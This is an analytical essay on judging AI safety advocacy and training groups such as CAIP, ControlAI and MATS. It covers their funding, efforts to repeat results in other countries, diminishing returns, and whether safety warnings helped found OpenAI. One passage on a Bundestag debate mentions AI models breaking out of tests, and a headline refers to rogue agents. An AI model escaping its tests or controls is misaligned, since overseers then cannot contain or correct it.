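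In less than two years, with about six full-time staff on average, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 news items. These are outputs, and Green-Lowe listed outcomes separately, which many organisations fail to do. Three offices had accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, and three others had quoted its endorsement in press releases. A congressman CAIP endorsed had later written to AI companies about their security commitments, in language that partly echoed CAIP's questionnaire for candidates.

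Green-Lowe has put CAIP's cost at about $2 million, which is roughly $4,900 per meeting or $670,000 per amended draft if one assigns the whole cost to either. None of the three amended bills became law. He blamed an exceptionally unproductive Congress, and would not name the offices because that would break Washington's rules of discretion. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the changes were important or whether the offices would have made them anyway. Funders with contacts in Congress could ask, so they are better placed than public evaluators to judge this kind of work.

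CAIP mostly found it easy to raise money in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding each new employee and about one hour raising the money to pay them. But by May 2025 CAIP had asked eight donors and funders for money without success. They included Open Philanthropy, Longview, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had rejected an application in March 2024. Green-Lowe says they gave him no specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. He later complained that donors in AI governance may have nothing better than a "vibes-based metric" for comparing advocacy groups.

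He later published the rejections, which are the best available account of the funders' side. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy and accepted that it had made some progress with policymakers. But it doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record, although better than expected, fell short of the especially high standard for groups of its type. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), an American tax category that lets a non-profit lobby freely but does not let donors deduct their gifts. Many foundations cannot give to such groups, so tax law was partly responsible for the high standard. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that Longview's donors could not fund every promising opportunity in AI policy.

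A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought CAIP blurred the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone, and worried that it would give up clarity to gain influence. Green-Lowe replied by citing three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about extinction.

At least one large donor had tried to estimate CAIP's counterfactual effect. As Green-Lowe understood the method, the donor asked how much good CAIP's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He did not see why this counted against CAIP, because its proposals were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do more good if they did.

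An invented example shows how that method can go wrong. Suppose one group raises a modest bill's chance of passing from 40 to 41 per cent, and the bill would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Another group raises an ambitious bill's chance from zero to 0.5 per cent, and that bill would cut the risk by 2 points. Multiplying each bill's benefit by its chance of passing gives 0.041 points for the modest bill and 0.01 for the ambitious one. Multiplying by the *change* in that chance gives 0.001 and 0.01, so the second group has achieved ten times as much. Green-Lowe's objection is therefore sound in principle. But no donor can tell a 0.5 per cent chance from zero, and every group with a hopeless bill could make the same argument.

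Several people who discussed the appeal offered other explanations. One thought outsiders should hesitate before funding a group that every large funder had turned down, because funders have private information and little reason to publish their criticism. That is sensible advice, but the eight refusals are not fully independent evidence if some of the funders had listened to the same third parties. Others thought CAIP had lost its reputation because a well-connected co-founder left in 2024. Green-Lowe agrees that this mattered a great deal, and says the co-founder left after finding political change harder than he had expected. Some suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. SFF is a counterexample, since Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and his fund supported CAIP more than once.

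A former CAIP employee began a post-mortem believing that funders were broadly against advocacy, but changed his mind while writing it. People who knew the funding world told him that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more: it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise, and its staff had disagreed about strategy. He also thought that funders had set the bar for advocacy too high, and guessed that advocacy received about 2.5 per cent of all AI safety funding. He wrote that "we don't really know" whether CAIP made a difference. His account is more credible than most because he criticises his own former employer, but it cannot show whether a better-run CAIP would have been funded.

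### Would a scoring system help?

Green-Lowe concluded that funders should publish formal criteria and award points for meeting them. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. A panel of independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the results. He thinks funders should be able to overrule the total score if they explain why in writing.

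Such a system would have told CAIP what its donors expected before it hired ten people. It would also make it harder for grantmakers to prefer an applicant for reasons they would not admit to themselves. But an inspector can count flats, and everyone agrees that homeless people need them. Nobody knows how much a meeting with Congress is worth compared with a research paper, and a funder would have to decide that before it could award points for meetings.

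Green-Lowe also argues that if grantmakers cannot estimate micro-dooms even to the nearest factor of ten, they have no basis for choosing between projects and should fund every plausible one in the most effective category, which he believes is advocacy. This goes too far, because a grantmaker can often tell that one team is better than another at the same job without knowing how much the job reduces the risk. Comparing categories is harder, and he does it without the estimates he asks of funders. He counts about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, which may mean that advocates are scarce, but even a shortage would not show how much another advocate would achieve.

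Coefficient Giving already records forecasts for the grants it makes. Funders could also record forecasts for the applicants they reject and check them two years later. This would show whether a funder had underestimated rejected groups that found money elsewhere. It would not work for CAIP, which has closed and so has no later results to check.

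## Can other people repeat a success in other places?

A donor who pays a group to expand is betting that it can repeat what it has already done. The invented group that won 40 signatures from 100 briefings could expand by sending its own staff to another country, teaching a different group to give the same briefing, or hiring ten times as many advisers at home. People call all of these replication, but success at one is weak evidence that the others would work.

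If the group's own staff win 40 signatures from 100 briefings abroad, the original result probably didn't depend on one parliament's habits or a lucky year, though it might still depend on the staff. If people outside the group win 40 with the same script, the method works without the people who invented it, which is what ControlAI means by a scalable process. If they fail, the result is harder to interpret, because they might have used the script badly. Hiring ten times as many advisers tests whether the method still works at a larger scale. Briefings could work in twenty countries with one adviser in each, and adding nine more advisers to each country could still produce little more.

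### ControlAI in three more countries

Most of the evidence comes from ControlAI sending its own people to new places. In March 2026 ControlAI wrote that its early results in the United States, Canada and Germany "show that our playbook can be replicated across borders". By then it had repeated the briefings and could cite hearings in Canada, but its Canadian statement did not become public until June. The table gives the latest figures, with Britain for comparison.

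| Country | Advisers | Briefed | Public supporters | Political action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 3 | 160+ meetings by May 2026 | 125 by May 2026 | Debates, an amendment and a bill |
| Canada | 1 | 135+ lawmakers by November 2026 | 40+ | Committee hearings |
| United States | 1, then 2 | 18 members of Congress and 90+ offices by March 2026 | No published total | Advice on a bill |
| Germany | 1 | No separate total | No published total | None clearly linked to ControlAI |

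Canada comes closest to fully repeating the success. Samuel Buteau, who runs the work there alone, held his first meeting in July 2025 and had briefed 89 lawmakers after about half a year. He reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, written as Ishual (2026), that the total was over 135 by late November 2026, about a third of the Canadian Parliament. More than 40 parliamentarians publicly support the campaign.

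Supporters of the Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* ask the government to negotiate an international regime that would prohibit superintelligence, while supporters of the British version ask only for binding regulation. Forty Canadian supporters from 135 briefings would be 30 per cent, compared with about half in Britain, but one would expect a lower rate for a harder request.

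But that 30 per cent is probably not a true conversion rate. In early June the Canadian page listed 13 supporters, one of whom, Martin Champoux, had signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois's MPs. At about the same time, a supporter of the campaign counted 33 politicians who backed it. The two figures would match if ControlAI counts each of the Bloc's roughly 20 MPs as a supporter. If so, about half the Canadian total may come from one party's decision. Winning over a party could matter more than getting 20 separate signatures, but it doesn't show that 20 people changed their minds after a briefing.

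ControlAI says it has also appeared before four parliamentary committees in Canada, two in each house, and a Senate of Canada record shows Connor Leahy giving evidence remotely on 15 April 2026. ControlAI's claim that its work led to hearings is harder to confirm. When a Senate committee began a study of AI, human rights and economic security, its chair said it would look particularly at marginalised groups and at work, according to another Senate record. Senators with those interests might have held hearings anyway, and ControlAI's contribution may have been to get them to discuss extinction.

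The Canadian government has not adopted the campaign's aim. When asked in September 2026 whether AI posed an existential risk, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that "we take all the risks seriously", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). On the same day he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI developed by LawZero, a non-profit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The investment funds a safer way to build AI, which many supporters of a ban would consider a different goal.

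Canada is also ControlAI's main evidence that beginners can do this work, but Buteau was a beginner only in policy. He had more than ten years' experience in AI and had been a senior safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where he worked directly with Bengio. A Canadian senator has better reasons to meet him than to meet a new graduate. His results show that the method can work in another country, but to show that it works with ordinary staff, ControlAI would need similar results from several less qualified recruits.

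In the United States, ControlAI had met with 18 members of Congress and with staff at more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. ControlAI says this took five months, but lgonza and the co-author report the same counts over about nine months, which would nearly halve the monthly rate. ControlAI either skipped the signature step or has not published its results. In August, its home page gave totals for British and Canadian supporters but not for Americans.

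Political action followed anyway. According to Miotti, ControlAI shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* says the bill would also pause advanced AI development until guidelines are in place. ControlAI's draft would let other AI development continue. So ControlAI probably influenced the bill, but Sanders and Casar did not adopt its draft unchanged.

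They also acted when many politicians were looking for something to propose. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers promoting new rules in a month when a departing Anthropic researcher's warning had spread widely online. A policy adviser quoted in it said most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. If so, one resignation reached more of Congress in a week than ControlAI's briefings had in months, although lawmakers who had already been briefed may have been readier to act on the news.

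Germany is the weakest case. ControlAI says the number of lawmakers it had briefed in Canada and Germany combined rose from about 50 to over 100 in early 2026, and Canada probably accounts for most of them. It joined the German parliament's register of lobbyists that January. It stated its aim there as reducing risks and building up safety standards and oversight for advanced AI, and did not mention a ban (Lobbyregister, *Sichere KI-Entwicklung*, 2026). In April, a German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* named one supporter and still contained the phrase "Canada should negotiate" in reference to the treaty. It was apparently an unfinished draft, so the single name is not a fair measure of the German campaign.

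The German parliament has since debated AI safety at least twice, but it had other reasons to do so. dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) reports that in September the Green leader Franziska Brantner called for stronger supervision, citing recent cases of AI models breaking out of tests. A member of the far-right AfD said that nobody could want a superintelligence that had slipped out of control. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) reports that in November the Greens proposed binding safety requirements and a study of how to shut systems down in an emergency, and that members sent the motion to committee. Neither account mentions ControlAI.

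Repeating the British results in the United States may also matter more than repeating them in several other countries. A reader of ControlAI's plan argued that at least 90 per cent of its growth should be in the United States, because Congress treats even the European Union's AI law with derision and would not follow Canada's example. On this view, the Canadian result is useful mainly as practice. ControlAI's staff replied that two or three highly motivated middle powers could start an agreement and let the Americans take over negotiations later.

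### The same method in other hands

ControlAI's method, the Direct Institutional Plan, is to design policies against superintelligence, explain them to everyone who takes part in democratic decisions, and ask each of these people to take a public position. Anyone can try it, and members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded, have done so.

Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* reports that the group contacted hundreds of lawmakers in several countries, held dozens of in-person meetings and ran more than ten community events. It lists no signatures, declarations or policy changes. If "hundreds" means 300 and "dozens" means 40, about one contact in eight led to a meeting, which would be respectable for volunteers. But the figures are too vague to compare with ControlAI's, and they don't show how many lawmakers decided to support the campaign, which matters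 most.

The group has also built MicroCommit, a service that sends small tasks to its roughly 1,500 users. Torchbearer Community says its tools, "along with ControlAI", generated 140,000 messages to lawmakers. ControlAI reports more than 200,000 messages, so the two totals probably include many of the same ones.

Torchbearer Community counts the creation of PauseAI Germany as a legal entity among its results. In January 2026, PauseAI Germany registered to lobby for a ban on superintelligence under international law, to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus and strong public support (Lobbyregister, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme*, 2026). This shows that volunteers can set up an organisation with similar aims, but registration is only the start of the work.

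In May 2026 lgonza and the co-author said they planned to examine how volunteers and other organisations fare with the method, including those trained by Torchbearer Community, to separate the method's effect from how well ControlAI carries it out. Torchbearer Community says it is still building the training programme. Because ControlAI and Torchbearer Community share founders, a stronger test would use an organisation with no ties to either. ControlAI could give it the briefing and the statement, leave it to work in a country where ControlAI has no staff, and agree in advance to publish the number of lawmakers approached, briefed and signed up. Even ten signatures from 40 briefings in such a test would be better evidence for the method than another hundred collected by ControlAI.

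### What more money would buy

ControlAI expects later advisers to do better than the first, and thinks their advantages also apply in other countries. Staff in Canada, Germany and the United States can open by mentioning the British supporters, and each week's improvements to the briefing go to colleagues in every country.

There are three main reasons to expect the opposite. The most interested lawmakers will tend to accept meetings first. The others have limited time, which a second adviser can't increase. As a campaign becomes visible, its opponents also have more reason to respond.

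The invented group's first 100 briefings cost $120,000 and produced 40 signatures, at $3,000 each. At the same total cost, the next 100 might produce 50 signatures at $2,400 each if existing support attracts more, or only 20 at $6,000 each if the easiest lawmakers have already signed. In the second case, the group could still report an average of $4,000 for all 60 signatures, but a donor deciding whether to pay for more briefings needs the $6,000 figure.

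ControlAI's totals show signs of both effects. It had briefed 279 lawmakers across its four countries by March 2026 and more than 400 by August, a rate of about 24 a month, up from roughly 17 a month before. But more staff in more countries could produce this rise even if each person achieved less. ControlAI's count of British supporters was 125 in May and still "over 125" in August, which suggests a slowdown unless ControlAI had not updated the page.

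The change is easier to see in Canada, where one person has done all the briefings. Buteau briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026. ControlAI put the Canadian total at more than 120 after just over nine months, which would be around April if the count starts with his first meeting. If so, he added only about 15 more by late November. Parliament's summer break explains some of this, and he may have counted more strictly, since his own total includes only meetings of at least 30 minutes. He also says he gave more than 200 briefings, so about 65 were presumably return visits. Those visits may have been the best use of his time if officials need to hear a message several times. But one adviser cannot keep reaching 34 new lawmakers a month in a parliament with fewer than 450 members.

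With $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 advisers to brief the US Congress, and believes they could in principle meet all 535 members within three to six months. Each adviser would have to meet five to ten members a month, up from about three for its first American advisers, by ControlAI's own figures. Those first advisers each reached about 15 offices a month, so the plan is realistic if meeting an aide is enough. ControlAI says it doesn't know how often its staff would meet the members themselves.

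ControlAI's own guesses imply that returns fall as its budget grows. It gives itself a 10 per cent chance of securing a ban with $50 million a year and about 30 per cent with $500 million. Each percentage point therefore costs $5 million a year for the first $50 million and about $22.5 million for the next $450 million. ControlAI also expects thirty times the advertising money to produce only ten to fifteen times as many views, and plans for the possibility that it produces only four times as many. A donor who thinks extinction is likely could still consider the later percentage points worth the higher price.

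Some opponents have already responded, and they can use success in several countries against the campaign. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative American site, treats the similar wording of the British and American bills as a sign of foreign coordination. It quotes a report in *TIME* that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one. ControlAI regards British support as an advantage when it approaches lawmakers elsewhere, but some American conservatives may see that support as a reason to refuse. In Canada, Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, told the audience at Solomon's conference that percentages for the risk of extinction were a "gut vibe check" and misled the public. One article and one speech are not organised opposition, but a larger campaign should expect similar responses.

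### Whether training survives growth

MATS has tested growth for longer than ControlAI has. Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, MATS grew from about 64 places to about 120, while the number of applicants grew fivefold.

The share of fellows who publish has not fallen so far. MATS's list of publications suggests that about 76 per cent of fellows in the two cohorts after winter 2023–24 published, compared with 65 per cent of that winter's fellows, who had longer to do so.

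That doesn't show that the training improved. MATS had more applicants to choose from, AI tools have made papers quicker to write, and a count of papers doesn't measure whether anyone needed them. The two later cohorts averaged about 74 people each on this list, so the figures do not yet cover a cohort of 120.

A shortage of mentors may limit MATS's growth before a shortage of applicants does. Nearly all the mentors who answered its survey said they couldn't take on another fellow without slowing their own work. MATS can recruit new mentors, including former fellows, but they may be less experienced than the first ones. To check whether research quality falls as cohorts grow, MATS could ask reviewers to rate papers from small and large cohorts, with names and dates removed, and compare fellows with similar application scores. If papers from the larger cohorts were worse, MATS would have to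 weigh the drop in quality against the number of extra researchers trained.

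## Can an organisation meet its targets and still make the risk worse?

Suppose the invented group's briefings convince its 30 extra signatories that superintelligence is possible and would be enormously powerful. Some might later vote for a ban. Once a rival country refuses to join one, others might decide that their own country has to build superintelligence first. The group would report 30 extra signatures at $4,000 each either way.

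Misjudging whether a group helps or harms is worse than misjudging the size of its effect. A donor who overestimates a helpful group's effect tenfold still does some good, but a donor who expands a harmful group adds to the harm. Even a group that will probably help can raise the risk on average. For example, a group with an 80 per cent chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and a 20 per cent chance of raising it by 0.5 points raises it by an average of 0.02 points. One reader of ControlAI's plan made this point after another had called the plan "worth a shot", a phrase that suits bets whose worst result is that nothing happens.

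The usual measures can't show whether an organisation has made the risk worse, because counts of briefings, signatures, papers and careers can't be negative. A comparison group would show how many signatures the briefings caused, but not what the signatories went on to do. Abramovitch and Chen's unit for comparing AI safety videos allows negative scores, but the evaluator has to decide beforehand which messages are harmful.

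### Warnings that helped to start companies

In early 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and said the best thing he had seen on the subject was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email he sent on 25 May to Elon Musk, who shared his concern. Altman thought humanity could almost definitely not be stopped from developing AI, and wrote that in that case it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and he and Musk launched OpenAI that December.

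This is nearly conclusive evidence that warnings helped to create OpenAI. Altman had accepted that the technology was dangerous, but concluded that he should build it. Musk gave a similar account in 2026, when he testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*.

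Altman later partly credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* accepts this, but Smoking Robot (2023) presents it as a retort to Yudkowsky's criticism of the AI industry, so it is weaker evidence than the emails. The Spectator also reports that Yudkowsky helped to introduce the founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought, to their first funder. People who warned about AI may therefore have helped both DeepMind, which frightened Musk, and OpenAI, which he co-founded in response.

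The founders also had ordinary commercial motives. Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* that Altman told a conference in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. He said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research if he were president. That month he also suggested to Musk that they delay a letter about regulation until their laboratory was under way.

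OpenAI and DeepMind began competing for staff on the day OpenAI launched, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016, Musk wrote that OpenAI would lose to DeepMind unless it hired the best people in the world, whatever that took.

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared the company's promise to share its technology with sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb. The following January, a correspondent sent Musk the essay and warned him that OpenAI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that it would make sense to share less as the technology advanced, and Musk agreed. That answered the objection to openness, but neither man discussed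 whether a second laboratory would make the first one hurry.

Anthropic's origins are similar. Dario Amodei, who had co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, left with several colleagues to found a company that they thought would take the danger more seriously. The company became another competitor at the frontier, and many of its early staff and funders came from the effective altruism movement, which had spent years warning about the danger.

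It is much harder to establish whether the warnings made the world more dangerous than whether they contributed. Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's launch ruined humanity's chances of survival and outweighs everything else its founders have done. Defenders reply that Google already had DeepMind, and that without worried founders the leading companies might have been banks or technology firms with no interest in safety. They also point out that ControlAI relies on the heads of AI companies having acknowledged the risk. Opponents answer that scientists would have taken the risk seriously anyway once they saw capable models, and that OpenAI mainly made those models arrive sooner. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, as saying that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something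 was going wrong".

Settling the dispute would require knowing how fast Google would have moved without a rival. The 2026 lawsuit between Musk and Altman could not settle it. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) reports that the judge told the lawyers the trial was not about AI's safety risks, and observed that Musk was building an AI company himself despite his fears. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a witness for Musk, testified that the winner-takes-all contest was itself a threat to humanity. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and it rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

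### Would politicians react differently?

When ControlAI published its plan in 2026, a critic argued that raising awareness of AI risk had led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that raising it among governments could start an arms race. ControlAI's staff replied that Altman starts businesses for a living and Amodei was an AI researcher, so each had carried on with his usual work. They said that many people share decisions in a democracy, which should favour caution if those people understand the danger. They added that a government would not gain power by building a system that escaped its control.

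The critic drew the opposite conclusion from the first point, arguing that if people carry on with their usual work, informed politicians will want AI for military and social control, because a politician's work is to get power. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) had similarly predicted that the US government, once convinced that AI is immensely powerful, would fund it for military purposes, as it has done with other important technologies for a century. Both sides can cite nuclear weapons, since governments built them and later agreed to limit them.

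Legislatures' behaviour so far supports ControlAI's case. Lawmakers in contact with it have proposed emergency shutdown powers and bans, and none of the parliamentary actions it counts is a call for a national superintelligence project. But backbenchers don't control armies or research budgets. ControlAI itself expects the executive branch to negotiate any treaty, and the harm its critic fears would also start there. A supporter of the plan who had spoken to two American state politicians found one very sensible and the other concerned with the United States winning the AI race. Two conversations are too few to show which reaction is more common.

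ControlAI's rules for counting public declarations also have a gap. Altman's 2015 post warned explicitly of extinction, so it would have counted if he had been a lawmaker briefed by ControlAI. Yet three months later he was proposing a Manhattan Project for AI. ControlAI could close the gap by recording what each speaker wants to do about the danger.

### Graduates at AI companies

Training programmes face a similar problem when their graduates join the companies racing to develop AI. When MATS asked mentors to assess its fellows, it treated an offer from an AI company's safety team as a sign of quality.

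It is unclear how many alumni take these jobs. MATS's 2025 survey implies 81 per cent, which is hard to believe because almost all the respondents also appeared to work at AI safety organisations. MATS also claims that about 80 per cent of alumni work on AI safety or security, but this figure doesn't separate those inside AI companies from those at independent institutes.

People who welcome these jobs argue that someone has to make the most advanced models safe, and that only employees can work on them before release. Transformer reports that safety researchers have persuaded companies to devote significant computing power to alignment, and that researchers are quick to criticise companies with weak safeguards. If a careful graduate turns the job down, the company may hire someone less careful.

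Objectors reply that safety work often improves the product. Researchers trained models on human feedback to make them follow people's intentions, and the same technique made chatbots far more useful to customers. A respected safety team can also help a company attract staff and reassure politicians, which critics call "safetywashing". Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complains that some people in AI safety still regard certain companies as the good guys, even though all of them are racing. Graduates can move from a safety team to ordinary product work, whatever their motives for joining.

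This dispute can determine whether a programme appears to do good or harm overall. In an invented example, 50 of a programme's 100 graduates work for independent safety groups, 40 work on AI companies' safety teams and 10 help to make models more capable. The programme can truthfully report that 90 per cent work on safety. An optimist scores each independent researcher +1, each member of a company safety team +2 and each of the other ten −3, for a total of +100. A pessimist who scores each member of a company safety team −1, and agrees about everyone else, gets −20.

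More complete alumni data would not show which total is right, but looking at what the 40 produced could help. An evaluator could ask how often their work delayed or changed a release, how often the company used it to improve a product, and whether outside researchers could use it. Companies keep much of this secret, so programmes would have to ask alumni in confidence.

### The dispute over a mass movement

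The critic who expected politicians to seek power wanted a public movement strong enough to overrule them. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would probably do more harm than good. He wrote it in September 2025, shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.

Part of Leicht's argument is that AI safety has no measure of progress comparable to road deaths. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. When AI safety leaders want to change a demand, they can't show supporters that the old one has stopped working, and supporters may treat the change as betrayal. Useful demands also go out of date quickly. Leicht gives the examples of a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a rule for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, both of which he considers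 unworkable now.

PauseAI's demand for a halt until development is safe and under democratic control is general enough to avoid that problem. But Leicht thinks politicians can satisfy vague demands with laws that do little to prevent catastrophe. He also expects stronger popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies, to take over the movement.

Leicht also worries that organisers would damage support that already exists. He thinks the Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 because senators believed the public opposition was genuine. Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn led much of that opposition. If AI safety funders had organised it, supporters of the ban could have called it fake. Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work on laws against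 child sexual abuse material.

Campaigners reply that politicians will not wait for experts. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI in any case, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, wants to appeal to people's worries about children, jobs and data centres. Extinction ranks last among the public's concerns about AI in the poll that Transformer cites, so a movement that waits for people to put it first may stay small. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying with popular support, though it took 20 years to get its first major law.

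ControlAI is somewhere between the two. It wants two million supporters, but it dropped its campaign against deepfakes to focus on extinction. Its staff blame the environmental movement's failures partly on a lack of focus, which led campaigners to oppose nuclear power. This focus reduces the danger of capture while ControlAI chooses the messages, but it may be harder to maintain once supporters organise their own events.

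De Simone says PauseAI US must avoid the party divisions of climate politics "at all costs". Opposition to the Senate proposal crossed party lines, which is a good sign. But the 2026 bill to ban superintelligence came from Sanders and Casar, both on the left, and at least one conservative site attacked it as foreign-inspired. The sponsors' politics don't show whether voters are dividing in the same way. Finding that out would take repeated polls that record respondents' party.

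The most serious allegation is that a movement attracts violence. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist, reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI, allegedly made a threat. Then on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, and had also condemned violence after the earlier threat. Within the next two days, police arrested two other people for shooting at the house, but they reportedly had no connection to the first man.

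If the allegations are true, these events show that someone close to a peaceful group can turn to violence, but not that the group made it more likely. A book or documentary could spread the same belief that everyone is about to die, with no organisers to notice when someone is troubled. Transformer argues that political organisation gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not produced the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. That is reasonable evidence against a simple link between frightening messages and violence, though many climate campaigners describe a slower danger than the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

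Leaders can still make violence more or less acceptable. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

Even peaceful confrontation can help or hurt more moderate groups. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says that a radical wing sometimes raises an issue's profile for everyone, but sometimes discredits the whole movement, particularly when people turn violent. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate, but doubts that the public would see them that way when both have the same funders.

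### What an organisation could count

An organisation could watch for polarisation by tracking the gap between parties as well as average support. Suppose 60 per cent of voters in each of two equally large parties favour a ban. After a campaign, support is 75 per cent in one party and 50 per cent in the other. Average support has risen to 62.5 per cent, but the parties are now 25 points apart. If a treaty needs votes from both parties, the campaign may have made it less likely. Comparing regions with and without the campaign would help show whether the campaign or national politics caused the gap.

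Polls should also ask what people fear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic Foundation research in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, even though campaigners were talking about extinction more. Their messages may have put people off, or people may have become used to chatbots. A change that large could also come partly from differences in the questions, and the fall might have been steeper without the campaigns. To look for the campaigns' effect, a campaigner could compare countries that had many such messages with countries that had few. If this kind of concern fell while dislike of AI grew, that would fit Leicht's fear that other causes will take over.

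A programme could publish how many of its graduates work in independent safety research, company safety teams, the development of more capable models, policy and everything else, and update the figures every two years. This wouldn't settle the disagreement about company safety teams, but readers could decide for themselves how much weight to give each category. It would also show how many graduates who started in safety had moved to building more capable models.

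Opponents' spending is easy to observe but hard to interpret. By April 2026 Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. ControlAI's staff doubt that their own growth would have much effect on opponents' spending. But Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written a safety law, which suggests that opponents do respond to particular threats. A group could record opponents' spending in each state before it promotes a bill there, then check whether spending rises. If it rises while support holds, opponents may simply be taking the group seriously. If support falls too, the group has reason to reconsider.

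All these measures work best for harms that many people cause a little at a time, but OpenAI came from a handful of people. A group promoting Bostrom's book in 2015 would probably have recorded OpenAI's launch as a success, with two famous converts, a $1 billion funding commitment and a plan to require board approval before releasing any dangerous technology. A poll or a count of readers would have given no warning. Asking Altman what he intended to do about the danger might have revealed the problem, since he told Musk his intentions in May. ControlAI could ask its most influential supporters the same question and track what they do for years, because one who decides to build superintelligence before anyone else could do more harm than the other signatures do good.

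## How do self-serving rationales arise, and what guards against them?

A *self-serving rationale* is a justification that people accept because it favours them, not because the evidence supports it. For example, someone who promoted Bostrom's book in 2015 and then celebrated OpenAI's launch would have sincerely believed an explanation of events that happened to flatter them. AI safety groups run a high risk of this because their results are slow and mostly hidden, so events rarely contradict a mistaken account. They also choose their own measures of success, and their income and standing depend on being judged successful.

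Psychologists call the process *motivated reasoning*. Ziva Kunda argued in an influential 1990 review that people want to feel reasonable, so they look for facts and principles that support the conclusion they want, and accept it only if they find enough. An organisation that cannot observe its effect on its final goal can nearly always find more such facts, whereas a shopkeeper with no sales soon runs out.

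In a 1995 study, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of students to play the two sides of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, read the same file and try to agree on a payment. Of the pairs who knew their side before reading, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned it afterwards. Knowing their side first seems to have biased how the students read the file. An organisation reading its own results is always in the same position as those students, because it knows from the start which answer it needs.

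Overconfidence can also spread without bias. Suppose 20 groups honestly estimate their own effect, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If donors fund the five groups with the highest estimates, most of those five will probably have overestimated their effect. Hiring works in a similar way, because people who doubt a plan are less likely to join the organisation carrying it out.

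### Arguments that fit any conclusion

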